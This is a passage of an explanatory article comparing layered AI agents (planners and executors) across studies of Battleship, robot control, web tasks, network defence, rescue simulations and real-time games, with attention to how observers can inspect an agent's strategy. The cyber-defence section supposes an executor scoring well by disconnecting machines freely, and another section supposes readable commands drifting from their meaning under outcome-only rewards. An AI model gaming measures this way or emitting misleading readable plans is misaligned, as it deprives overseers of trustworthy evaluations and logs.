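Designers can make the software around the LLM easier to inspect. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) describes an agent for a version of Battleship in which the player can ask questions as well as shoot, and a tenth of the answers are wrong. Ordinary code estimates where the ships are and chooses each move. Every change to the agent's policy has to pass a check, and the code records the values that allowed the change.

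The gate uses a measure of confidence,

$$c_t = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_{\text{pred}} + e_{\text{cal}})$$

where $e_{\text{pred}}$ is a running average of how wrong the agent's predictions have been and $e_{\text{cal}}$ is a running average of how far its stated probabilities have been from actual results. With errors of 0.4 and 0.3, confidence is 0.65. The gate opens only if confidence is below a threshold (normally 0.72), has been low for at least two turns, and the last revision was long enough ago. A simulation of the next move must also predict an improvement. Either a fixed set of rules or a small Gemma language model then writes the new policy settings.

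An observer can therefore look up why each revision happened. In one game, the fixed rules revised the policy on turns 2, 12 and 15, and the agent won. With revision switched off, it lost on the same board. Jung and Son compared boards and found that revision tended to help when the agent had been confused for several turns, and to hurt when its confidence dipped only briefly. A designer could fix that specific fault by making the gate wait longer. However, each version played only three games per board, so some of the differences between boards are probably due to chance.

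The language model's revisions added little. Jung and Son raised the confidence threshold to 1 to give it more opportunities, but because of the other conditions, the gate still opened on only 4.3% of turns. Accuracy rose by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of shots that hit with the share of the ships found. The agent won 53.7% of its games, compared with 55.6% when the fixed rules wrote the revisions. With 54 games per version, each win rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped or hurt. A larger model might also have written better revisions.

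By contrast, the code that plans each move raised the win rate from 50.0% to 74.1% without any language model. Jung and Son state that the confidence intervals for these two figures don't overlap, but the printed intervals overlap slightly. GPT-5 mini won 77.8% of games when it chose every move itself. In this game, a designer could use a planner that people can inspect line by line and lose little or no performance. Battleship suits this approach unusually well because code can calculate the probability of each ship's position, and few businesses could write down the equivalent for their customers.

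### Words or vectors

All these agents receive their strategies as words, numbers or code. Robot designers often have to choose between words and a latent vector, which is a list of numbers that one neural network produces for another and that people can't read directly.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that expresses its strategy in words, for jobs such as clearing tables and making sandwiches. The strategy layer is a model that takes in camera images and the user's request, and writes a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", once a second or whenever the user speaks. A second model, the executor, turns the command, the images and the positions of the robot's joints into movements.

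Because the commands are in words, a user can read them as the robot works and correct it. If the robot reaches for something the user wants to keep, the user can say "that's not trash", and the strategy layer immediately writes a new command. It can interpret the remark because it also has the images. The user doesn't need to know how the executor works.

Hi Robot also shows how easily an observer can read the wrong text. The strategy layer can add a spoken reply to the user, and the program removes this reply before it passes the command to the executor. The reply therefore has no direct effect on what the robot does next, so an observer checking the robot should log the commands instead.

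Even the commands may not fully control the movements, because the executor also receives the camera images. If a piece of lettuce is the only object within reach, the robot may pick it up whatever the command. A swap test would put lettuce and tomato side by side, change only the object named in the command, and check whether the arm goes to the other one.

Two other robot controllers, Fast-in-Slow and LeVERB, pass latent vectors between their levels. The main advantage of a vector is how much information it can carry. A choice among 1,000 commands contains at most about 10 bits, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$, while a vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 8,192 bits. A network won't use all of that, but the vector can express details that are awkward to put into words, such as the exact angle of a wrist or how quickly to loosen a grip.

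A word interface also takes more work to prepare. Shi and colleagues had to cut recordings of the robot into skills lasting one to three seconds and label each one. They then used another model to generate requests that could have led to each skill. Training can shape a latent vector without such labels by adjusting it in whatever way improves the robot's movements.

However, people can't read or edit the vector. They can train a probe, a small model that predicts something from the vector, such as which object the robot is about to grasp. But a probe detects only what its designer thought to look for, and the executor may not use that information. An observer can still run the swap test by inserting a vector from another moment and measuring how the robot's movements change. This can show that the vector controls the robot, but not what the vector means.

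Strategies written in words can have this problem too. If both levels are trained together and rewarded only for the outcome, "pick up the lettuce" could gradually come to mean a particular arm movement that works well in training, whether or not there is any lettuce. Human labels, like those in Hi Robot's training data, help keep the words close to their ordinary meaning.

To compare the two interfaces directly, researchers would need to train the same robot twice on the same recordings, once with words and once with vectors, and measure both its success and how well people could predict and correct its movements. Shi and colleagues report that Hi Robot did better than a single-level robot and versions with a general-purpose model as the strategy layer, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using words. It is therefore still an open question how much performance, if any, a robot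 loses by using a readable interface.

A designer could also pass the executor both a sentence and a vector. The robot would then look as transparent as Hi Robot, but the executor might learn to rely only on the vector. To find out, an observer would have to change each one while keeping the other fixed.

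## Weak executors, unworkable subgoals and late plans

A separated agent can revise its strategy at sensible times, notice when conditions change and follow its plan closely, and still fail. The executor may make too many mistakes, the plan may contain a step that no executor could complete, or conditions may have changed before the plan is ready. All three problems can appear in a log as a subgoal that the executor never achieved, but they need different remedies, so a designer has to find out which one caused the failure.

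### Why execution errors compound

Suppose the strategy layer writes a workable plan with probability $p = 0.8$, each plan has $n = 8$ subgoals, and the executor completes each subgoal with probability $q = 0.9$. If failures are independent and the agent never recovers from one, its probability of success is

$$S = p\,q^n = 0.8 \times 0.9^8 \approx 0.34$$

The next table varies these invented numbers.

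| Agent | Plan is workable | Each subgoal succeeds | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 90% | 34% |
| Better planner | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| Perfect planner | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Better executor | 80% | 97% | 63% |
| Original executor, one retry per subgoal | 80% | 99% | 74% |

The better planner makes 75% fewer errors than the original and the better executor makes 70% fewer, but the better executor helps far more because the planner has to succeed only once and the executor eight times. With only one or two subgoals, the better planner would help more.

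Retries help this much only if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but an executor that overlooks a menu once will often overlook it again.

The executor runs at every step, so designers can save money by making it small and using the expensive model only for planning. On long tasks, this can put the weaker model in the role where errors do the most damage.

### Good plans in weak hands

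A designer can test whether an executor is weak by giving it plans that people have already checked. Aghzal, Stein and Yao did this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) with 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of a shop's nearest branch. Experts had marked the steps that each task requires, and the researchers turned these into plans with about three subgoals each.

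With these plans, an executor based on GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, carried out the whole plan 38.5% of the time and completed 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. If the subgoals were equally hard and failed independently, GPT-5 nano must have completed about 73% of the subgoals. Most of these tasks would therefore have failed no matter how good the planner was.

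The executor made basic mistakes. About a third of its actions left the page unchanged, and 32% of its jumps to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. When the model had to write out each action and its target in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with only 2% when it picked from a numbered list of possible actions. A list is therefore a simple way to prevent most invalid actions, but Aghzal and colleagues found that a model using one tended to pick arbitrarily when it was uncertain.

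These success rates are approximate, because GPT-5 nano also judged whether the agent had completed each subgoal and task. The researchers checked 50 judgments of each kind by hand and agreed with 82% of those on subgoals and 86% of those on tasks.

### Changing the planner, then the executor

In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) studied the same problem in simulated computer networks. A scripted attacker scans the network, spreads from machine to machine and finally disrupts a server. Every five steps, the defender's strategy layer picks a subnet (one section of the network) to protect. At every step, the executor disconnects a machine, sets up a decoy or does nothing.

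The researchers trained both levels of the baseline as small policies with reinforcement learning, separately for each network size. They then replaced the planner with a language model not trained on the task, and finally replaced the executor as well. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of steps on which the attacker spread to another machine, and the second is the percentage on which it disrupted its target.

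| Machines in network | Both levels trained | Llama plans, trained executor acts | Llama at both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.32 / 1.22 | 7.15 / 16.45 | 1.15 / 0.10 |
| 100 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 1.40 / 0.05 |
| 1,010 | 17.95 / 15.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

On the two larger networks, the new planner helped somewhat, but the new executor helped far more. On the smallest network, the new planner without the new executor made disruption far more common, and four of the other five language models also increased it. This is probably because the executor had learned to act under a different planner and met unfamiliar situations under the new one. If so, an executor's performance depends on which planner it works with, and a designer who upgrades only the planner may need to retrain the executor.

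If replacing the planner doesn't change the outcome, the executor may be weak, and the designer should look at it next. On the largest network, three planners (Llama and two Qwen models) gave identical results with the trained executor, to two decimal places. Every run used the same random seed, so either the planners chose the same subnets or the choice made no difference to what the executor did.

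A language model isn't always a better executor. On the largest network, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model let the attacker spread on 17.00% of steps when it both planned and executed, compared with 11.15% when it only planned. With a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in security, the figure was 1.30% on the smallest network but 14.45% on the largest.

The trained and untrained controllers also differ in size and prior knowledge, as Doppalapudi and colleagues acknowledge, so the study doesn't compare methods on equal terms. It never pairs a trained planner with a language model as executor, so it doesn't show whether the better planner helps when the executor is good. All results come from one random seed, with 20 episodes per version.

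The defender's reward includes a penalty for disconnecting a healthy machine, but the study reports only how often attacks succeed or fail. An executor that disconnected machines freely would score very well on those measures. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a new planner wasn't enough than that the new executor was as good as its results suggest.

Park and Kwon's experiments with Multi² also suggest that the executor is worth improving, since their agent did worst when only its strategy layer learned from rewards. Besides a stronger model or more training, the executor may benefit from a check after each subgoal, so that it can retry a failed subgoal before starting one that depends on it.

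### Subgoals that no executor could complete

Sometimes a competent executor fails because the subgoal is unworkable. A strategy layer works from a description of the situation, which may leave out what the executor can do or what the environment allows. For example, the shop's weekly policy might be to match every rival's price within five minutes, although the executor acts once an hour. A more capable model acting on the same hourly schedule would fail just as often.

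An unworkable subgoal typically fails repeatedly under different executors while other subgoals succeed. A single log is rarely enough to distinguish it from a weak executor. In one of Aghzal and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find deals for a park called Great Escape on the website of its owner, Six Flags. The plan was to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. The executor tried three times to select the park from a menu and failed each time. An observer can't tell from this whether the park was missing from the menu or the executor used the menu incorrectly. The human plan went to the park's own page instead.

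The agent's plans often contained more than the task needed. Those written in ordinary language averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with 3.0 in the human plans, and 29.4% of their steps had no match there. The researchers also had the model write plans in PDDL, a formal notation that specifies the conditions each action needs and the effects it has. These plans averaged 4.4 subgoals, and only 15.4% of their steps had no match in the human plans. The same executor did nearly as well with them as with the human plans. But the model still has to guess the conditions on pages it hasn't visited, so even a formal plan can depend on a filter or button that doesn't exist.

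Aghzal and colleagues then let the agent replan once if a subgoal kept failing. The model received a record of what had worked and what hadn't, and either continued from the last success or started again. With GPT-5 nano, both subgoal completion and task success rose substantially. But the new plans resembled the human ones less, as the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL. A plan's resemblance to an expert's is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent can carry it out.

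The drop in resemblance may be partly an artefact. The replanning prompt includes an instruction to leave out completed steps, and the scoring may count those steps as missing. The rise in success could simply come from the extra attempts that replanning gives the agent, and the study has no comparison with repeating the old plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest executor, gained little from replanning, as we would expect if a workable plan helps only an executor that can carry it out.

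### Mistakes despite complete information

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because language models also write unworkable steps when they have all the rules. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four language models 50 planning puzzles, such as delivering packages by truck and plane or assigning hospital patients to beds. The language models read complete descriptions of the puzzles in ordinary language, and a formal model of each puzzle, hidden from them, checked every action. In the hospital, for example, a plan has to allow for the dirty bed left when a patient is discharged.

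With each of six ways of prompting for a complete plan, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable puzzles included a step that was impossible at that point. These plans made up 89% of the failures. The best combination of model and prompt, GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step, solved 77.5% of the solvable puzzles.

The same models did worse when they acted one step at a time. They could look up the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt. The best of these agents, which used ReAct, solved 40.0%. It could have avoided doing worse by using four queries to get the full description, then writing a complete plan and carrying it out within the call limit. But agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions.

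This comparison favours planning ahead, but it doesn't test a layered agent. The puzzles never change by themselves, so a fixed script works as well as an executor that responds to the state.

Ten of the 50 puzzles had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. They made the opposite mistake, calling a solvable puzzle impossible, once in 1,440 attempts. A strategy layer with this tendency would keep issuing new subgoals for an unreachable goal. If the shop owner asks for the lowest price in the market and a 30% margin on every kettle, the right response may be that no policy can achieve both.

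In one design, a separate call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it, but this didn't help. The agent recognised none of the impossible puzzles, and it ran out of calls on 15.0% of its attempts at solvable ones, compared with 0.6% for plain ReAct.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately tested models without built-in reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, which are now far behind the best. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. They also ran each combination only once on 40 solvable puzzles, so their results can't reliably rank the prompting methods.

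As one remedy, they suggest having ordinary code check whether an action is possible before the executor takes it. The agent would then get an error message instead of making a fatal mistake, although they haven't tested whether agents would recover. Someone also has to write the rules for the check, which is feasible for hospital beds but not for most websites.

Where no such rules exist, the executor can supply the missing knowledge. Aghzal and colleagues recommend letting it report that a subgoal doesn't fit what it finds, so that it doesn't have to click on something at every step. The agent can also explore before committing to a plan. The safest arrangement is a fixed set of skills, like the four that the language model chose from in Hösch and colleagues' arena game. The model then can't set a subgoal that matches no skill, though it can still choose the wrong skill for the situation.

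### Why planning time can't be scheduled away

The simple model of the revision interval assumed that each new strategy fits current conditions perfectly at the moment it takes effect. But if planning takes $L$ steps, the strategy is already $L$ steps old by then. It loses $Ld$ in its first step, $(L+1)d$ in the next, and so on, where $d$ is the loss that each step of ageing adds. With $c$ for the cost of a revision and $K$ for the interval, the mean loss per step becomes

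$$L(K) = \frac{c}{K} + \frac{d(K-1)}{2} + dL$$

writing $L(K)$ for the loss, as before, and $L$ alone for the delay. The last term doesn't contain $K$, so no revision interval can reduce it. With the earlier values of $c = 9$ and $d = 0.5$, the best interval is still 6 steps, with a loss of 2.75 per step. A planner that takes 4 steps adds another 2.00.

This assumes that the executor keeps working under the old strategy until the new one arrives. If it waits instead, the agent also loses the chance to act in the meantime.

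### Stopping the clock

A designer can detect late plans by running the agent twice, once in an environment that pauses while the model thinks and once in one that doesn't. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, using simulated fires, floods and storms in which an agent rescues objects of different value. Without the pause, the simulation advances 30 frames for every second of thinking, and the agent stands still until the model answers. The table shows the share of total value that agents rescued from fires.

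| Agent | Mean response time | Simulation pauses | Simulation continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.0 s | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 s | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 s | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 s | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The agents that rescued more value in the paused simulation lost more when it kept running, and Claude went from first place to last. Most benchmarks for agents also pause, so a designer who picks a planner by its benchmark score may pick one that is too slow for the job.

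The response times depend on the companies' servers and on the models available at the time. A 13-second answer would be no problem for a shop that revises its prices every hour.

### Detecting an outdated plan

To cope with slow answers, Zheng and colleagues have the language model write an ordered list of objects to rescue, which the executor works through without calling the model again. The program records the situation at the time of planning and later compares it with the current one, which gives a staleness score:

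$$\text{score} = w_1 S_{\text{time}} + w_2 S_{\text{position}} + w_3 S_{\text{objects}} + w_4 S_{\text{hazard}}$$

The four parts measure how much time has passed, how far the agent has moved, how much the objects have changed and how much the hazard has changed. Each $w$ is the weight of one part. The program discards the list and requests a new one when the total reaches 0.6.

Changes to valuable objects count more. An object worth $v$ has a weight of $1 + \beta v$, and $S_{\text{objects}}$ is the changed objects' share of the total weight. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the scene contains a handbag worth 5 and a hairbrush worth 1. Their weights are 6 and 2, so $S_{\text{objects}}$ is 0.75 if only the handbag has moved and 0.25 if only the hairbrush has.

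This trigger can fire before the agent has failed at anything, unlike one that waits for a run of poor results. But the score is a sum of four parts, so an important change in one of them may not be enough to fire the trigger. If each part had a weight of 0.25, the loss of every object on the list would add only 0.25 to the score, well short of the threshold.

While the executor acts, a second language model call runs in the background to check whether the current target still makes sense and suggest another if it doesn't. In one fire, its suggestion led the agent to pick up a nearby object before crossing the room for the next one on its list.

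Averaged over the three hazards, the agent rescued 0.40 of the value with the cached list and 0.44 with the background check added. Zheng and colleagues compare this with 0.25 for GPT-3.5, the best of the ordinary language model agents. But their system used a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-5. That version reached 0.35 when it chose each action itself, so the fairer estimate of the gain is about 0.09. They also didn't test the cached list without the staleness score, so the score's contribution is unknown.

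### Planning and reacting at the same time

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Jijia Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes HLA, an early agent designed to deal with slow planning. HLA plays the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with a human partner. A large language model interprets what the partner wants, a smaller one picks the next task, and ordinary code makes the moves.

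Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that in earlier two-speed designs, the levels either work independently or one has to wait for the other to finish. In their system, AgileThinker, the fast level can read the slow level's unfinished reasoning.

AgileThinker runs two language models in parallel. The planning thread reasons about a snapshot of the game for as long as it needs to produce a plan of several moves. The reactive thread starts shortly before each move is due. It receives the latest state and whatever the planning thread has written so far, and must choose a move within a fixed number of tokens. Its prompt describes the planning thread's reasoning as a reference that may be out of date.

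In one game of Snake, a reactive agent acting alone went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. A planning agent working alone identified the trap but couldn't yet use that to choose a move, because it was still working on the state from two moves earlier. In AgileThinker, the reactive thread found the warning in the planning thread's unfinished reasoning and steered towards a safer apple.

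Wen and colleagues tested the agents on Snake, Overcooked and Freeway, a game about crossing traffic. Each game advances every time the model has written a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. The table gives the average score over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score any agent achieved.

| Tokens per game step | Reactive thread only | Planning thread only | AgileThinker |
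|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Planning alone was good enough with plenty of time, but it performed much worse under time pressure, while AgileThinker lost much less. The reactive agent similarly struggled as difficulty increased. With 8,000 tokens per step, it matched AgileThinker on easy games (0.89 against 0.88) but fell behind on hard ones (0.15 against 0.50). Running both threads therefore helps when a task needs long reasoning but changes too fast for the agent to wait for it.

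These results come from DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. With the later V3.2, which has a better fast mode, the advantage disappeared under the greatest pressure (hard games with 4,000 tokens per step), where AgileThinker averaged 0.39 and the reactive agent 0.42. If the planner has too little time to work out anything useful, its unfinished reasoning may only distract the executor.

The reactive thread also needs enough time to use the advice. Scores were low when it had only 500 tokens. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens for Freeway and 2,000 for the other two games, so the designer has to tune the allowance for each task.

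The games also run much slower than "real-time" suggests. DeepSeek's service took about six minutes to generate 8,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues repeated the test with one game step every six minutes of actual time, and AgileThinker again did best in all three games. This confirms that counting tokens is a fair substitute for measuring time, but the agent is far too slow for real traffic.

AgileThinker loses some of the transparency that designers hope to gain from a separate strategy. The text that guides the executor is an unfinished train of thought that grows at every step, so an observer has no settled statement to read in advance. The design also works only with models whose reasoning the program can read. Wen and colleagues couldn't access Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, so they gave the reactive thread only finished plans. On Freeway with 8,000 tokens per step, this version scored 0.31,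 not much better than the 0.25 for planning alone.

### When plans expire before they are ready

An agent could instead discard each outdated plan and start again, but it may take a very long time to produce one that is still valid. Suppose changes that invalidate a plan occur at random, once an hour on average. A plan that takes $T$ hours to write is still valid when it is finished with probability $e^{-T}$, so the agent needs $e^T$ attempts on average.

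| Planning time | Plan still valid when ready | Average attempts | Average time to a valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 90% | 1.1 | 7 minutes |
| 1 hour | 37% | 2.7 | 2.7 hours |
| 2 hours | 14% | 7.4 | 14.8 hours |

Doubling the planning time from one hour to two makes the wait more than five times as long. A simpler plan can therefore be worth more than a better one that takes twice as long.

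Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, studied this problem with a conventional route planner, not a language model. The maps had obstacles that appear and disappear at times the planner knows. One of their agents plans a route from the current moment, checks whether the route is still valid when planning ends, and plans again if it isn't. This agent often failed on difficult problems, even though its search examined about a million possibilities per second. A fast planner can therefore still finish too late if the problem is hard enough.

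Their alternative is to plan for every possible starting time in advance. In their example, a robot has to deliver a meal but doesn't know when the cook will finish. The fast road takes 10 minutes and the slow one 20, and a train blocks the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. If the robot starts planning at 3:19 and needs two minutes, its plan to take the fast road will be ready just after the train arrives. It can avoid this by working out the best choice for each departure time beforehand:

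| Departure | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Before 3:20 | Fast road |
| 3:20 to 3:30 | Slow road |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | Wait for the train, then take the fast road |
| After 3:40 | Fast road |

When the meal is ready, the robot only has to look up the answer. A plan for every eventuality is usually impossibly large, but Thomas and colleagues prove that this one grows at most in proportion to the number of periods in which each place or move is safe.

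The proof depends on complete knowledge of when the roads will be open, which few strategy layers have. Even without knowing when a rival will start a price war, the shop's strategy layer can write a policy for one during a quiet week, along with policies for a failed delivery or a sudden rush of orders. The executor can then switch to the right policy within the hour, if the strategy layer anticipated the event and the executor can recognise it.
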